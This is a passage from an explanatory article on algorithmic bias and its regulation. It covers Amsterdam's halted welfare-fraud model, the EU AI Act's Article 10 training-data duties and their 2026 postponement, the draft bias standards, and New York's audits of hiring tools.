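Amsterdam asked its Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, for advice in late 2021. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop the project. It argued that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control over how the city used algorithms.

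The city removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it continued with the project. It argued that a more accurate model would subject fewer people to needless investigations. De Koning thought the council would never have approved, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

That reply didn't answer the council's main point. Removing a variable can make a model fairer, but it doesn't show that the city needs to score every applicant. De Zwart made a similar argument in November 2023, when he advised the city to stop because the benefits were too uncertain to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He later suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

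Amnesty International went further in June 2026 and called for a ban on all government risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026). The strongest argument against such a ban is that officials have to choose whom to investigate somehow, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory, but said the council had always objected to that too.

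### Did the audit fail?

The checks before the pilot didn't show how the model would behave in use. Based on them, the city told the public that the model was fairer and more accurate than its staff, and neither claim clearly held up. But the city had planned to measure bias again during the pilot, and it ended the pilot within months when it couldn't rule out discrimination. By contrast, Rotterdam used its model for about four years, and UK police went back to a face-search setting they knew was biased.

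If the pilot counts as part of the audit, the audit worked, but a wrongly flagged applicant in the pilot could face a real investigation while waiting for money. The city might have avoided this by repeating its earlier trial with the reweighted model, new applications and no consequences for applicants. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A trial without consequences can reveal some wrongful flags before they lead to investigations, but it can't show how staff will treat people once the decisions are real.

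Applicants still didn't get a fair process after the pilot stopped, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but never systematically corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

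## The European Union's duty to examine training data

From 2 December 2027, organisations that build AI systems for uses such as hiring, lending and welfare in the European Union will have to examine their training data for bias before release. The duty comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It was originally due to start in August 2026.

### Which systems the duty covers

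Article 10 applies only to "high-risk" systems. Most of these serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit, assessing students, deciding on welfare or matching faces. Others are regulated products, or safety components of them, such as medical devices that an outside body has to assess. Annex III would cover the hypothetical bank's loan model and Amsterdam's Smart Check, and the mole app would probably count as a medical device. Twitter's cropping software would fall outside Article 10.

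The duty falls on the developer, whom the Act calls the "provider". The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer", and a city that builds and uses its own model is both. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. If a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's model, the two must agree in writing on what information and access the model's supplier will give.

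### What developers must examine

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The article applies to training data, test data and validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model while they are building it. For systems that don't learn from data, such as those with hand-written rules, it applies only to the test data.

Developers must have suitable procedures for choosing a design, for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for recording where the data came from. They must assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify any gaps. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement could have exposed the fault in the hospital risk score, because its developers would have had to write down that they were treating cost as a measure of need.

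Developers must look for biases likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, such as a welfare model retrained on the results of investigating the people it flagged. The article doesn't specify a measure of fairness or require equal error rates, so it doesn't forbid every disparity.

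### What counts as representative

Datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out both qualifications, but it isn't legally binding. Without these qualifications, hardly any dataset would comply. The mole company, for instance, can't have every benign mole examined under a microscope. It could afford to have other doctors relabel a sample, so a regulator could reasonably expect it to.

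A dataset has to suit the people and setting the system is intended for. Rotterdam would have struggled to defend a welfare dataset with so few young people. The company that assesses photographs of moles would have to consider that its training photographs came from specialist cameras, while its users take theirs with phones.

A dataset that matches the population may still not be enough, because the article also requires "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups the system is intended to be used on. The mole dataset matched the app's expected users by skin type but had too few cancers on darker skin for a reliable test. A regulator could call that insufficient, although the Act sets no minimum number. The company could meet the requirement by adding another clinic's photographs, since the article lets developers combine datasets.

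### Using sensitive data to find bias

To check whether its hiring tool rejects disabled or Muslim applicants more often than others, a company needs to know which applicants are disabled or Muslim. But the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, tightly restricts the use of such information. According to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the restricted categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality aren't among them, so companies can check for disparities by sex, age or nationality under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

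The AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The law gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. Article 4a allows these additional organisations to look for bias under the exception but doesn't oblige them to.

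Using the data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or gets access to the data.
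- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data wouldn't work.

Some of these safeguards may make audits harder. The ban on outside access could prevent a company from giving the data to an independent auditor. The deletion rule could hinder later checks. Amsterdam's correction seemed to work until the pilot, when the bias reversed. A city that corrected an ethnic bias in the same way might have to delete its ethnicity data and collect them again for the pilot.

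The exception also doesn't supply data that an organisation never had. The organisation could ask volunteers for it, as Sony did for its image set, but they may differ from the people the system will assess. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* also raises the concerns that organisations could abuse the exception and that having data on ethnicity doesn't guarantee they can build a fair system. The risk of abuse is a reason for strict safeguards. No audit can guarantee a fair system, but without the data an organisation may not be able to measure the disparity at all.

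### When the duty starts

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10 was due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

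Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which they said would raise the cost of complying. They made the exception for sensitive data available immediately so that developers can start looking for bias.

The Omnibus exempts a system from the duty if it is already on the market on the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to new private customers without meeting Article 10. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

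### Standards still in draft

Article 10 leaves the detail to "harmonised standards", technical documents that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it complies with the law. A regulator who disagrees has to prove that the system does not comply.

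The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS notes that the accelerated drafts cover datasets and bias, among other subjects, and that critics think a smaller group weakens the principle of consensus. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

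So far the Official Journal lists only one of the standards, on quality management. The two that matter most for Article 10 are still drafts. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The other draft, prEN 18283, covers bias from algorithm design as well as from data, and opened for public comment in October 2026.

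*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the bias draft. Developers would identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and, before running any tests, decide how large an error they will tolerate. They would record all this in a "bias profile". The draft would require them to test the data and the system's outputs, but it only recommends testing how the system affects people in the real world.

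Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a developer from finding a gap of seven percentage points and then deciding that eight is acceptable. But the developer still chooses the measure. The hospital risk score would have passed if its developers had chosen to compare forecast and actual costs by race. To detect the unfairness, an inspector would have had to question the decision to predict costs.

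### Arguments about a duty before release

People harmed by a biased system often can't tell, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss many faults. Some checks, such as counting records by age, take little work before release. A legal duty would also give product teams a deadline for fairness tests, which they otherwise tend to put off.

The most obvious objection to the duty is its cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. That is about 5% to 8% of what Amsterdam spent on its welfare model, and a company with many customers could spread the cost among them. Filling a gap in the data could cost far more, judging by what Sony paid for its image set. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands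 too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands.

Critics can fairly call terms such as "sufficiently representative" vague, but requiring a fixed number of examples would work badly. The right number depends on how large a disparity matters, which differs between a cancer test and a tool that sorts job applications. The standards could require developers to calculate this number and publish it.

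The most serious worry is that developers will do the checks only to document them. Napolitano points out that most developers of systems on the Annex III list will assess themselves, and some can declare that their system isn't high-risk. According to the Omnibus, biometrics is currently the only area on the list where outside assessors may be involved. The bias profile will go to the authorities but not to the public, so a rejected job applicant won't know which measure of fairness the developer chose. Bodies that enforce equality law can provide some outside scrutiny by requesting the documents through the national regulator, but they need a reason to do so.

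Amsterdam found in its pilot that even checks made in good faith have limits. That is a reason to keep the checks before release and also test results afterward.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Regulators can also judge a system by its results. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that Facebook showed advertisements in France for preschool teaching jobs to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanic jobs to women 6% of the time. Equality regulators in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling and said its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. The regulators didn't need Meta's training data, but they depended on an outside group to investigate.

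New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires tests of the results of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. Employers must have a tool independently audited for bias before they use it (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023) and every year after that. They must also publish the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

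The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. This ratio is easier to calculate than error rates, because nobody has to establish which applicants were qualified. But it can miss serious faults, as it would have with the hospital risk score.

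Few employers have published audits. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such tools and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether a tool is covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the published figures are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

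New York City did little to check whether employers were following its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed nothing, and has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

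European regulators will face a similar problem with developers who decide that their systems aren't high-risk. The Omnibus requires developers who rely on the Act's exemption for listed uses to document their reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Inspectors will be able to check the systems in that database, but it won't include those of developers who never considered whether the Act applied to them.
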